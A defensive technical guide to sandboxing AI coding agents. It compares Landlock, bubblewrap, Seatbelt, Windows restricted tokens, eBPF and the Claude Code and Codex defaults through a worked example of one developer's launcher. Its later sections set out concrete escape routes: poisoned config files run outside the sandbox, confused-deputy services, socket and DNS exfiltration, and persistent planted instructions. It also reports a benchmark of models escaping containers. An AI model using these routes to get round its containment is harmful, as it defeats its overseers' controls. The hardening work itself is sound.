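| Copy-on-write workspace | Appears among the changes | Appears among the changes | Someone or something has to check the changes |

On her Linux machine, Ana should move the agent's settings out of the workspace if the harness allows it, and mount whatever has to stay as read-only. The agent can then work in the project normally, and the protection doesn't depend on Ana reviewing anything. A copy-on-write workspace is worth adding when she leaves the agent unattended with files that would be hard to restore.

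### Open files, bind mounts and overlay file systems

Landlock's rules don't cover files that are already open, so the launcher should close its open files before starting the agent. When a process opens a file, Landlock determines whether the process may later truncate the file or send commands to a device through that handle. A process can therefore hold the same file open twice with different rights, if it opened the file once before the restriction and once after.

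Read-only mounts have the same limitation. A file that the launcher opened for writing through the original mount stays writable after a read-only mount covers it. An open directory still leads to the original mount, so the launcher re-enters the workspace in step 5.

Bind mounts can also make the writable area larger than Ana expects. Suppose she has bound `/home/ana/photos` to `/home/ana/shop/photos` so that the shop can use her pictures. The agent can't write to the photos through their original path, but when it tries to write to one through the workspace, the kernel walks up from the photo to `/home/ana/shop`, finds Ana's rule and allows the write. Before she makes a directory writable, Ana should check whether anything else is mounted inside it. If the agent only needs to read the photos, she can mount them read-only.

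In some older kernels, Landlock mishandled directories moved out of a bind mount, which could give a process more rights than its rules allowed. Salaün lists the fix among Landlock's errata. Ana's launcher doesn't need to test for it, but she should keep the kernel up to date.

OverlayFS, which many containers use, combines a lower and an upper directory into a third, merged one. Changes go to the upper directory, and the lower one stays as it was. Landlock treats all three as separate trees, so a rule on one does not apply to the others. If Ana's launcher grants writing only on the upper directory, for example, the agent can't write in the merged one. The rules should therefore name the merged directory, where the agent works.

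### What write denial protects

Without write denial, an agent could make changes that take effect after its session ends, which security specialists call persistence. Besides shell startup files and the harness's own settings, Anthropic warns about programs in the directories the shell searches for commands.

Ana's rules prevent this outside the workspace. The agent can't change her shell's startup file, replace a program she uses or plant a hook in another project. If it makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction, it can damage files only in the shop and the temporary directory. Ana still has to be careful with the shop, because the agent can change files there that she or other programs will run later.

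Write denial also protects the rules for later sessions, as long as it covers the launcher, its list of writable directories and the harness program as well as `.agent/`. If Ana kept a start script in `/home/ana/shop/scripts`, the agent could edit it, and she would then run the new version without any restriction.

Every extra writable directory needs the same scrutiny. Build tools often keep a cache in the home directory, and Anthropic recommends adding such a directory to the writable paths instead of running the tool outside the sandbox. That is usually right, because the sandbox still restricts the tool everywhere else. But if Ana's shell or another program runs files from that directory, the agent can leave code there that runs after its session ends. Ana should add the narrowest directory that works, or give the agent a separate cache that nothing else uses.

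## Choosing a mechanism on Linux, macOS and Windows

Ana's launcher uses Landlock and read-only mounts because she works alone on a Linux machine. Colleagues with a Mac or a Windows laptop need other mechanisms, and the administrator of a shared server has options that Ana lacks. The mechanisms differ in the privileges they require, what they can restrict, and how much they slow down or break ordinary tools.

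### Denying by default

Whichever mechanism Ana uses, she has to decide what happens to an action that none of her rules mention.

If she allows writing everywhere except in a list of dangerous places, she has to think of every file in her home directory that some program will later run. If she forgets one, nothing breaks, and she may not find out until an agent has written there. If she denies writing everywhere except in a list of permitted places, a forgotten entry makes a build fail, and she can fix it the same day. UT Austin's slides make a similar point about command rules, which can't block a command they don't match. Denying by default also works better when new programs are installed, because they may load their settings from directories that no existing list of dangerous places includes.

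OpenAI's first sandbox for Codex on Windows restricted network access by setting environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and by placing dummy versions of the SSH programs ahead of the real ones. This stopped most ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Wiesen therefore calls the protection "advisory" in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

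Claude Code on Linux runs a sandboxed command in a network namespace, a separate set of network connections with no link to the outside. The command can reach the outside only through a proxy that checks the destination. According to Anthropic, most database clients ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to permitted hosts. This is inconvenient, but it also keeps tools that nobody planned for offline.

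The inconvenience is the main argument against denying by default, since users who keep hitting failures may switch the sandbox off. As a compromise, Claude Code and Codex both deny writes outside a few directories but allow reads almost everywhere. This suits Ana's write rules, because her agent needs to write in only a few places, but it leaves her private keys readable. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so she has to deny access to the keys herself. Codex users can also deny reads across the whole disk, then allow only the project and a minimal set of system paths that common tools need.

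### Landlock with seccomp

Landlock doesn't need administrator privileges or namespaces, so a launcher can use it on almost any recent Linux machine. A seccomp filter can block system calls that Landlock has no rules for.

*Sandlock* combines Landlock rules that deny by default with a seccomp filter that lists the calls to refuse or send to the supervisor and allows the rest. If a later kernel adds a dangerous system call, the filter will allow it until someone updates the list. Anyone who relies on such a filter should therefore update the sandbox along with the kernel.

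For Ana, the main drawback of Landlock is that it can't protect `.git/hooks` inside a writable project. Codex has the same difficulty. On Linux it normally uses bubblewrap, and Landlock only on machines where bubblewrap won't work. According to a July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run commands under policies that the available mechanism can't enforce. Refusing is better than silently dropping the exceptions, which would leave the protected paths writable.

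### Bubblewrap

Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a command in new namespaces. It sets up mounts like the ones Ana's launcher creates directly. Codex, for example, uses it to mount the whole file system read-only, add the workspace as writable, and then make the protected paths inside the workspace read-only again. Bubblewrap can also give the command its own network namespace and hide the machine's other processes from it.

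An ordinary user can run bubblewrap if the kernel lets unprivileged programs create user namespaces. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default AppArmor policy prevents this. The two vendors suggest different remedies:

- Anthropic tells users to add an AppArmor profile that lets `bwrap`, bubblewrap's executable, create user namespaces. The permission doesn't extend to the commands that `bwrap` runs.
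- OpenAI's *Sandbox*, in a version from June 2026, gives a command that turns off the restriction for every program on the machine.

Both remedies need administrative rights. Anthropic's is clearly better, because there is no reason to expose more of the kernel's code to every program just to run a sandbox. The profile should work for Codex too, since Codex uses the installed `bwrap` if it finds one.

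When Claude Code uses bubblewrap, it creates an empty read-only placeholder wherever a protected file doesn't exist yet, and removes it after the command. If something kills the session first, the placeholders stay behind, and later sessions can't save settings at those paths until the user deletes the placeholders. Git commands such as `git merge` also fail under bubblewrap if they need to replace a protected file.

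An unprivileged container doesn't allow Bubblewrap to mount a fresh `/proc`, as it normally does. Claude Code has a setting that reuses the container's own `/proc`, but sandboxed commands can then see information about other processes. Anthropic advises using this setting only if the container already provides enough isolation.

### AppArmor and SELinux

Ubuntu comes with AppArmor and Fedora with SELinux, but having them installed isn't enough to restrict an agent. AppArmor restricts a program only if a profile applies to it, and Fedora's standard SELinux policy doesn't restrict most programs that a logged-in user runs.

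An AppArmor profile usually applies to a program at a certain path. It lists the files that the program may read, write or execute, and AppArmor refuses everything else. A deny rule overrides any allow rule, so an administrator can permit writing in `/home/ana/shop` and still forbid it in `.agent` and `.git/hooks`. The profile also determines whether any other program it starts runs under the same profile, a different one or none.

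The administrator should apply the profile to the harness or its launcher, because a profile for Git would restrict Ana's own commits as well as the agent's. Every program started from the harness or launcher should keep the profile. If even one permitted program can start without a profile, the agent can use that program to escape the restriction.

SELinux uses labels instead of paths. Each process and file has a label, and the policy lists what each kind of process may do to each kind of file. An administrator could give Ana's hooks a label that the agent's processes may read but not write. A file keeps its label after a rename. But if the agent could rename `.git` and create a new one, the new directory would normally get the project's ordinary label, so the policy also has to forbid renaming `.git`. An AppArmor profile needs the same precaution because it depends on paths.

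The main drawback is the work of writing and maintaining the policy. A web server does roughly the same things every day, so an administrator can observe it for a while and list what it needs. A coding agent may use any compiler, package manager or test tool in any project, so policies for agents work best when they set general limits, such as which directories are writable, rather than describe each tool.

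In return, an administrator can keep users from removing the restriction, which Ana's launcher can't do. But a profile tied to a path doesn't apply if a user installs a second copy of the harness elsewhere. To prevent this, the administrator has to restrict the users' sessions too, or let agents run only under a separate account.

### eBPF programs on kernel security hooks

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running Linux kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. These programs can then run at the Linux Security Modules hooks, as AppArmor, SELinux and Landlock do, and can refuse an operation before it takes effect.

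Zheng and colleagues use these hooks in ActPlane because its rules need to account for earlier events, such as whether the tests have passed since the last edit. Landlock's rules can't do this. ActPlane supports up to 128 rules at once, and the largest set of policies in the repositories they studied had 66.

Loading such programs generally requires root or a specific capability, and the kernel must have this type of hook enabled. The kernel checks only that an eBPF program is safe to run, so its developer is responsible for making sure it enforces the intended policy. Ana would have to trust about 1,800 lines of ActPlane's kernel code in addition to the kernel itself. A process with administrative rights may be able to unload the programs, so the agent must not have those rights.

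This is more complex than Ana needs for a fixed list of protected paths. It makes sense for an organisation that already administers its developers' machines and wants to enforce rules about the order of events.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is part of the macOS kernel. A launcher gives it a profile, which is a text file of allow and deny rules, and starts a program under that profile. The rules can cover files, network connections and communication with other programs. The launcher needs no administrative rights, and the program and its descendants can't remove the restriction.

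Developers usually apply a custom profile with the `sandbox-exec` command. Apple deprecated the command years ago but hasn't removed it, and macOS still uses the kernel part to restrict apps from the App Store. Codex still starts its commands through `sandbox-exec`. Apple doesn't publish full documentation for the profile language and could change it. After a macOS upgrade, a profile may block something a tool now needs, or the command might disappear. Developers are therefore better off using a sandbox that a vendor maintains than writing a long profile themselves.

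A profile that denies by default has to permit many system services, or ordinary tools won't start. When a user restricts reading, Codex adds selected permissions of this kind instead of opening the whole system directory. Anthropic reports that programs written in Go, such as GitHub's `gh`, may still fail to verify encrypted connections, and that Git can't reach a remote repository over SSH from inside Claude Code's sandbox on macOS.

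Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages that macOS programs use to control each other, by default. If a user allows them, a sandboxed command can launch other applications outside the sandbox, with no prompt from Claude Code. The file rules would still restrict the command, but not the applications it launched. If Ana's colleague needs the agent to open a browser, it would be safer for the colleague to open it by hand.

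### Access lists and restricted tokens on Windows

Windows doesn't have a direct equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap for open-ended development work. Wiesen explains why OpenAI rejected three existing features before building its own sandbox:

- *AppContainer* restricts an application to resources that it declares in advance. A coding agent can't make such a list, because it runs whatever shells, compilers and package managers the task needs.
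- *Windows Sandbox* runs programs in a disposable virtual machine. The agent would have to work on a separate desktop instead of in the user's own project with the user's own tools. The Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.
- *Integrity levels* prevent a process with a low level from writing to files with a higher one. To let the agent write, OpenAI would have had to lower the level of the whole project, and then every other low-level process on the machine could write there too.

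OpenAI instead combined access lists with write-restricted tokens. On Windows, each file has an access control list, which specifies what different identities may do with it. An identity can be a user, a group or one that a program creates for its own purposes. Each process carries a token with its user's identity and rights. If the token is write-restricted, Windows checks every write twice:

write allowed = (the user has access) and (at least one identity on the token's restricted list has access)

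Codex creates an identity called `sandbox-write` and grants it write access to the project and any extra directories the user has configured, but denies it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. The restricted list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group for all users.

If a colleague of Ana's had the shop on a Windows laptop, the checks would work like this:

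| File that the command tries to change | Does the user have access? | Does the restricted list have access? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file in the project | Yes | Yes, through `sandbox-write` | Allowed |
| Hook in the project's `.git` | Yes | No | Refused |
| Letter in the user's documents folder | Yes | No | Refused |
| Windows system file | No | No | Refused |
| File outside the project that Everyone may change | Yes | Yes, through Everyone | Allowed |

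The last row shows that a careless access list can weaken the sandbox. Before relying on this method, the colleague should check for directories outside the project that anyone can write to.

Access lists are stored on disk with the files, whereas Landlock rules exist only in the kernel's memory. Applying the lists to a large project can take a while, and every policy change requires updating them. They also remain after the session, which does little harm because only the sandbox uses the identity they apply to.

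These steps don't require administrator rights, but they don't reliably restrict network access. Windows Firewall can't apply a rule to an identity that appears only on a token's restricted list. It can block a user, but here the user is the developer, so the rule would also block the developer's own programs. OpenAI therefore added two local user accounts, one with a firewall rule that blocks outgoing connections and one without. Codex runs each command under one of these accounts, still with a write-restricted token.

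Creating the accounts and the firewall rule requires administrative rights once, during setup. OpenAI calls this version the elevated sandbox. The separate accounts can't read the developer's files by default, so the setup program has to grant them read access to the user's profile and to common program directories.

Users who can't get an administrator's approval can choose the unelevated version, which OpenAI describes as weaker but still useful. It keeps the access lists and restricted token but goes back to using environment settings to block the network. It also can't enforce every combination of readable and writable paths, and Codex refuses policies that this version can't enforce.

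### Start-up and running costs

An agent may run hundreds of short commands in a session, so a small delay at each start could add up. *Sandlock* measured this delay with `/bin/echo`, which prints its arguments and exits, on a laptop-class machine with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Across 20 runs after a warm-up, the median time with Sandlock was about 6 ms, roughly 5 ms more than without it. Docker, which runs programs in containers, took about 264 ms, or 44 times as long.

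The paper also lists approximate start times for other systems but doesn't describe how anyone measured them. Two of these systems need a brief explanation. gVisor handles a program's system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary process, and Firecracker starts small virtual machines. Multiplying each time by 200 gives the total for a session with 200 short commands:

| System | Time per start | 200 starts | Basis |
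|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 1.2 s | Measured |
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | 6 s | Approximate |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 20 s | Approximate |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 40 s | Approximate |
| Docker, run as root | 264 ms | 53 s | Measured |
| Docker, without root | 300 ms | 60 s | Approximate |

Sandlock therefore adds about one second in total, and Docker adds almost a minute. The agent spends much longer waiting for its model. Zheng and colleagues put a model turn at 2 to 10 seconds, so if each command needs one turn, the model takes 400 to 2,000 seconds over the 200 commands. Docker would then lengthen the session by roughly 3% to 13%, and Sandlock by no more than 0.3%.

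Ana can also avoid starting Docker for every command by starting one container for the whole session and running the agent inside it. Most of the start-up delay then occurs only once. The per-command figures matter only if each command needs its own restrictions. In that case, there is a good reason to prefer Landlock or bubblewrap.

Once a program is running, how much a mechanism slows it depends on where the mechanism makes its decisions. In *Sandlock*'s test with the Redis database, throughput with and without the sandbox differed by no more than the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76% of normal throughput. Landlock makes its file decisions inside the kernel, so the supervisor isn't involved. When the supervisor had to handle each network message, a small exchange between two local programs took 55 µs instead of 20 µs. That wouldn't be noticeable in a request to a package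 registry, but it could matter to a test suite that exchanges millions of messages with a local database.

ActPlane checks its rules at many kinds of operation, so its cost grows with the number of rules. Zheng and colleagues used a desktop with a 24-core Intel Core Ultra 9 285K processor and Linux 6.15.11, and ran each workload three times:

| Workload | Overhead with 32 rules |
|---|---|
| Replay of 68 agent tool actions, including 20 shell processes | 1.9% |
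| Build of the Linux kernel | 6.5% |

With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. An overhead of 6.5% would add about 39 seconds to a ten-minute build. The kernel build has more overhead because it opens files and starts processes almost continuously.

In measurements of individual operations with 32 rules, opening a file took 6.9 µs instead of 0.6 µs, and starting a program took 315 µs instead of 248 µs. The slower file access would add only about 63 ms to a command that opens 10,000 files. ContractWarden's test workloads did little except access files, so its higher overhead isn't comparable with ActPlane's figures for a build.

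No rule fired during ActPlane's overhead measurements, so they exclude the time spent handling violations. Sandlock's and ActPlane's developers each tested their own system on a single machine, and one researcher worked on both systems. The percentages will differ on other machines, but even twice the overhead would be a poor reason for Ana to go without a kernel restriction.

### What Claude Code and Codex restrict by default

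Many developers will use the sandbox that comes with their agent instead of building a launcher. The table below gives the defaults in Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from June and July 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| What it restricts | Shell commands and their descendants | Shell commands and their descendants, and built-in file operations |
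| Where commands may write | Working directory, a temporary directory for the user, and directories the user adds | Working directory and temporary directories, including `/tmp` |
| Protected in the workspace | Claude Code's settings and extensions, Git hooks and configuration, shell startup files, editor settings | All of `.git`; `.agents` and `.codex` |
| Network | Only through a proxy, with no hosts permitted at first | Off |
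| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux and WSL2 | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows itself | No sandbox | Elevated or unelevated sandbox |
| If the mechanism is unavailable | Runs commands without a sandbox | Tries a fallback; refuses policies it can't enforce |

WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows, is the main way to sandbox Claude Code there without a separate container or virtual machine.

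The most important difference, shown in the first row, is whether the sandbox is on by default. A new installation of Claude Code checks commands only in the application, through its permission rules and either the classifier or prompts to the user. Ana has to run `/sandbox` or change a setting before the kernel restricts anything. Codex restricts commands from the start, although it may suggest read-only access for a folder that isn't under version control.

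The two products also behave differently when the sandbox can't start. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Ana can set `failIfUnavailable` to make it exit at startup instead, and she should, because otherwise a missing package removes the protection. Codex first looks for an installed `bwrap`, then tries its own helper, and warns the user at startup if the helper can't create a user namespace. On macOS, Codex doesn't run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the policy.

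If Codex's sandbox doesn't work inside a container, OpenAI suggests relying on the container and turning Codex's own restrictions off. The agent can then write to everything in the container, including the paths Codex normally protects and any project directory shared with the host. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, such as the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories.

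Claude Code's protected paths are close to Ana's rule. The agent can commit, because most of `.git` stays writable, but it can't change the hooks or `.git/config`. The sandbox also prevents commands from creating certain files at the top of the project, which Ana would probably have missed. If those files exist in an ordinary directory, Git can treat it as a repository and load settings from it. No allow rule can lift these protections. A user can remove them only by disabling the sandbox's file restrictions altogether.

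Because Codex protects all of `.git`, its agent has to ask for approval to commit. Developers who want the agent to commit by itself will find Claude Code's approach more practical.

Codex, like Claude Code, leaves some processes outside its sandbox. It uses separate controls for MCP servers and for commands that a user has approved to run without the sandbox.

These defaults change quickly. In version 0.115, Codex switched its Linux sandbox to bubblewrap and dropped support for WSL 1. Anyone using another agent, such as Cursor or Gemini CLI, should check the same points in its current documentation, starting with whether the sandbox is on and what happens if it can't start.

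### Matching the mechanism to the machine

A developer on a personal laptop mainly needs to protect files from the agent and can accept a restriction that the developer could remove. Usually nobody is watching a build server to see a warning, so every job should stop if its sandbox is missing. On a machine with several users, the administrator may need a policy that the users can't switch off. If the users might attack each other, they need a stronger boundary than any of these mechanisms provides, and *Sandlock* recommends small virtual machines.

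| Situation | Mechanism | Privilege needed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux laptop | Bubblewrap, or Landlock with read-only mounts | None on many systems; an administrator once on recent Ubuntu | Can protect paths inside a writable project |
| Linux laptop without user namespaces or an administrator | Landlock with seccomp, with protected files outside the project or a copy-on-write workspace | None | Works without namespaces |
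| Mac | Seatbelt, through the agent's own sandbox | None | Built in, and the vendor maintains the profile |
| Windows laptop | Codex's elevated sandbox, or a Linux sandbox in WSL2 | Administrator for the elevated sandbox's setup | Reliable file and network restrictions |
| Build server | One container per job, with an inner sandbox that fails closed | Administrator for the usual container setup | Pays the container's start-up cost once and protects paths inside the project |
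| Several users who trust each other | AppArmor or SELinux, with a separate account for agents | Administrator | Users can't remove the policy |
| Several users who may attack each other | A virtual machine for each user | Administrator | Doesn't rely on one shared kernel |
| Managed machines with rules about earlier events | eBPF programs, in addition to fixed file rules | Administrator | Can keep a record of what the agent has done |

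## What write denial does not prevent

Suppose Ana's launcher works as she intended, so the agent can't write outside the shop and its temporary directory or change the protected paths. The agent can still write a file that another program later runs, ask a background service to act for it, read Ana's keys and send them away, or ruin the shop itself. A flaw in the kernel could also remove the restriction altogether. More write rules would help with only some of these problems.

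### Files that programs outside the restriction run

The agent is allowed to edit the test runner's configuration file, which is an ordinary file in the shop's project. In many JavaScript projects this file is a program. When Ana later runs `npm test` in her own terminal, the test runner executes whatever code the agent put there, with all her permissions. The kernel has enforced every rule correctly, because the agent wrote only in the workspace and Ana started the tests.

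Project configuration often acts as code in this way. Developers want to download a project, type one command and have it work, so the project's files tell their tools how to compile, test, format and start it. Some of these files contain commands, and others name a program for the tool to load. This was reasonable while the people who wrote the files could run commands on the machine anyway. But when a restricted agent writes such a file, the program that reads it may have more rights than the agent, and the agent can then use those rights through the file.

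*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026, for the firm Pillar Security) reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could get past their restrictions, usually by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used.

For the shop, the main programs to consider are these:

| Program outside the restriction | What it takes from the project | Remedy |
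|---|---|---|
| Ana's editor | Tasks, debugging settings, locations of helper programs | Make the editor's project settings read-only and turn off automatic tasks |
| Ana's terminal | Tests, build scripts and their configuration | Run these commands through the launcher |
| The harness in a later session | Settings, hooks, MCP servers, instruction files | Make them read-only |
| A colleague's computer or a build server | Everything the agent has committed | Review the changes first, and run the build in a sandbox without deployment credentials |

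The instruction files in the third row contain only text, but they can carry an attack from one session to the next. An agent that follows a planted instruction could copy it into the instruction file, and the model would then read it at the start of every session. NVIDIA therefore includes these files in the configuration that an agent must not change. It also warns that a malicious hook in a repository's agent settings can affect everyone who clones the repository, so Ana's colleagues depend on her protected paths too.

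Read-only mounts suit files that the agent rarely needs to change, such as the editor's settings. But Ana can forget to list a path that needs protection, and she can't make the tests or build scripts read-only if the agent's job is to change them.

For those files, Ana can restrict the program that reads them. The launcher can start any command, so she can use it for her own `npm test` as well as for the agent. If the agent has added harmful code to the test configuration, that code then runs under the same write rules as the agent. Sandboxing the whole editor, as NVIDIA recommends, applies the same idea.

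Many editors and harnesses ask whether the user trusts a project before running its automation, but this offers little protection. A researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) says that everyone accepts the prompt because the tool is unusable otherwise. Ana has good reason to trust her own shop, but when she accepts the prompt she can't know what the agent will write there next week.

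A separate copy of the project works better. The agent gets its own clone and pushes its work to a branch on the code-hosting service, and Ana's editor opens only her copy. Git doesn't transfer hooks or `.git/config` during a clone or fetch, so changes to them stay in the agent's clone. It does transfer ordinary project files, so Ana has to review those before she runs anything. The branch also shows her which files the agent changed. Cohen and colleagues recommend keeping such a record and distinguishing between files from the user, the repository and the agent.

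### Background services that act for the agent

Landlock restricts the agent's process and its descendants, but not a background service that was already running. If the agent sends such a service a request, the service does the work in its own process, and the kernel checks the resulting writes against the service's rights. The service is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for a caller that lacks it.

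Docker's background service, for example, usually runs as root and can give a container access to any directory on the machine. An agent that can send requests to this service can in practice bypass Ana's write rules.

The problem can also arise by accident. Some build tools leave a server running so that the next build starts faster. If Ana built the shop herself this morning, the agent's build command may send the work to that server, which then writes its output without restriction. Cohen and colleagues also list package managers, language servers, device emulators and local databases as services that may be running on a developer's machine.

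Programs on the same machine often communicate through Unix sockets. A named socket has a path in the file system, but connecting to it doesn't count as opening a file for writing. Landlock's `WRITE_FILE` right therefore doesn't cover the connection, and a read-only mount doesn't prevent it. Noack (2026), in *[PATCH v7 00/11] landlock*, the proposal that added a control for named sockets, calls the previous lack of one a "surprising gap".

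The control is a file right called `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_RESOLVE_UNIX`, available since ABI 9. When a ruleset handles this right and a restricted process tries to connect to a named socket, the kernel does the following:

1. It follows the path to the socket.
2. If a process in the same Landlock domain or a nested one created the socket, it allows the connection.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a rule that grants the right on the socket or on a directory above it.
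4. If there is no such rule, it refuses the connection with a permission error.

Some sockets carry single messages without a lasting connection. For these, the kernel makes the check each time a process sends a message to an explicit address.

Step 2 keeps ordinary tests working. If the shop's tests start their own database, they can connect to it, because the database is under the same restriction and can't write anywhere that the tests can't. Only connections that lead out of the restricted process tree need a rule.

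Noack also explains that the developers added a new checkpoint to the kernel for this because the existing ones didn't receive the path that the kernel had already resolved. Resolving it a second time would have created a race between check and use, as in Janus. The developers couldn't rely on the path recorded by the service either, because the service may have created its socket in a different mount namespace, where the same path can lead somewhere else.

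Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, submitted this right for Linux 7.1 in April 2026, so many machines don't have it yet. On an older kernel, Ana's launcher can mount an empty directory over each directory that contains such sockets. The launcher could instead use a seccomp filter to stop the agent from creating Unix sockets at all, but this would break tools that use them to communicate with each other.

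With ABI 9, the launcher should handle the right and grant it nowhere by default. If the tests need the database that Ana runs outside the session, she can add a rule for that one socket. Some databases can write files or start programs for a user with enough privileges, so she then has to consider what hers can do. A separate database account with few privileges limits what the session can do through that socket.

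Other services listen on a network port. A separate network namespace cuts the agent off from these services and from abstract sockets, but not from named sockets, so Ana needs both controls.

### Reading secrets and sending them out

Ana's ruleset doesn't handle reading, so the agent can read every file that `ana` can read, including her private keys. To leak a key, the agent needs read access and a way to send data out. Blocking either one would prevent the leak, but neither block is likely to be complete.

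NVIDIA makes network limits mandatory but only recommends limits on reading outside the workspace. This priority makes sense because a network limit helps wherever a secret is stored. The workspace, which the agent has to be able to read, often contains secrets too, such as a `.env` file with passwords for outside services.

Landlock can restrict reading with two further rights, one for reading files and one for listing directories. Ana would grant them on the workspace, on system directories such as `/usr`, and on the few other places her tools need. Everything else in her home directory would then be unreadable. A process could still find out whether a file exists at a path it knows, and how large the file is, because according to Salaün, Landlock can't yet restrict the system call that provides this information.

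As with `.git/hooks`, Landlock can't protect a secret in the workspace, because it can't make an exception inside a readable directory. Ana can move the `.env` file out of the project or have the launcher mount `/dev/null` over it.

File rules also don't apply to environment variables, which are named values that each process passes on to the processes it starts. Developers often keep access tokens in them. If Ana's terminal has one, the launcher inherits it and so does the agent. The launcher should start the agent with only a short list of harmless variables. NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets separately so that the agent never shares them, and the proxy that holds Ana's Git token is one way to do that.

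Landlock's network rules are of limited use here because they can specify ports but not hosts. They have covered TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, since ABI 4, and UDP, which most name lookups use, since ABI 10. If Ana permits TCP connections to port 443, the agent can reach any secure website. A rule that allows name lookups permits port 53 on any host. A lookup can carry data out in the requested name, so NVIDIA advises restricting lookups to designated trusted servers.

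A stricter arrangement uses Landlock to block all ports and leaves one way out:

1. The ruleset handles every TCP and UDP right and grants none of them.
2. A proxy outside the restriction listens on a named socket.
3. One rule lets the agent connect to that socket.
4. The proxy checks the destination of each request.

Landlock's port rules don't cover less common protocols, so the launcher also has to block those with seccomp or run the agent in its own network namespace. If a tool can't use a proxy on a named socket, a small relay inside the sandbox can pass its traffic to the proxy. Ana may not want to do all this work herself, which is a good reason to use a sandbox that already includes a proxy.

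The proxy's permitted hosts still need to be chosen carefully. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), an agent that takes over a permitted service gains access to everything that service can reach. In OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, agents reached the open internet this way by exploiting flaws in the package service.

GitLab recommends four measures, which apply just as well to the proxy through which Ana's agent installs packages:

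- *Block requests that the agent doesn't need.* An agent that installs packages only has to download. It has no reason to call the proxy's administrative functions.
- *Limit the proxy's own connections.* If the proxy can contact only the package registry, an agent that takes it over can't reach much more than before.
- *Watch its traffic.* Package downloads are monotonous. Long connections, large uploads, calls to administrative functions or a series of requests for packages that don't exist all deserve an alert.
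- *Protect it like a public server.* The proxy's owner should assume that anyone who can influence the agent can attack the proxy.

Secrets can also leak through intentionally permitted output. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how an approved command's output can expose a secret when an automated workflow publishes it. No network rule would prevent this, because the publishing step is part of the workflow. The harness also has to send what the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. Only the read limits help in these cases, so secrets are best kept where the agent can't read them.

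### Damage inside the workspace

The agent can still delete the shop's product photos, introduce a bug into the checkout or remove a failing test. The kernel can't distinguish these writes from useful ones. NVIDIA excludes this problem from its guidance and treats inaccurate or manipulated output as the user's responsibility.

Ana can make the writable area smaller for some tasks. If a task involves only the checkout page, the launcher can mount the photos read-only. But the agent must be able to change the code it is working on, so Ana also needs a way to notice bad changes and undo them.

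If Ana commits her own work to version control before each session, the diff afterwards will show only what the agent changed, and she can restore any file from that commit. She should check deletions as closely as new code, since a deleted test causes no failure.

Because Ana lets the agent commit, most of `.git` is writable, so the agent can also destroy old commits. Codex prevents this by making all of `.git` read-only, but the user then has the inconvenience of approving each commit. Ana can instead push her work to the code-hosting service before the session. The proxy already prevents the agent from pushing to `main`, so the copy there stays intact even if the agent ruins the local one.

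Git also protects only the files that someone has added to it. Developers often leave out large photos, local databases and files with passwords. Ana needs a backup of these files outside the writable directories. Her existing rules keep the agent from changing a backup in `/home/ana/backup`, because they deny writes everywhere in her home directory except the shop.

The backup program runs outside the restriction, so it can copy the agent's damage into the backup. If it keeps an exact mirror of the shop, it deletes a photo from the backup soon after the agent deletes the original. Many file-synchronisation services do the same. The backup should therefore keep several dated versions, and its script should be stored outside the workspace.

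Landlock also doesn't limit how much a process writes. A runaway test can fill the disk from inside the temporary directory, and Ana's other programs may then fail to save their files. A size limit on the temporary directory, or a separate disk partition for the agent's work, keeps the test from using the space those programs need.

### Flaws in the kernel

The kernel stores Ana's restriction in its memory. If a flaw lets a process change that memory, the process may be able to remove its own restriction or become root. The rules for writing, reading and the network then all fail together. A flaw that has already been published is enough if the machine lacks recent updates.

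*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures how well models can find and use such weaknesses. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. An agent gets a command line inside a container and has to read a file on the host, the machine that runs the container. The agent is told that it has to escape, but not which weakness is present. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes from the container is still isolated from the real computer.

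There are 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers put there on purpose:

| Layer | Scenarios | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers | 4 | Access rights that are too broad |
| Runtime, the software that starts each container | 8 | A container with excessive privileges, or access to Docker's control socket |
| Kernel | 6 | A published flaw that the machine's owner hasn't patched |

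Experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need. Each model had five attempts at each scenario. In the first results, from March 2026, the large models did well at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve common configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that the models succeeded on misconfigurations and failed on kernel exploits, although the paper also mentions some success on harder kernel tasks.

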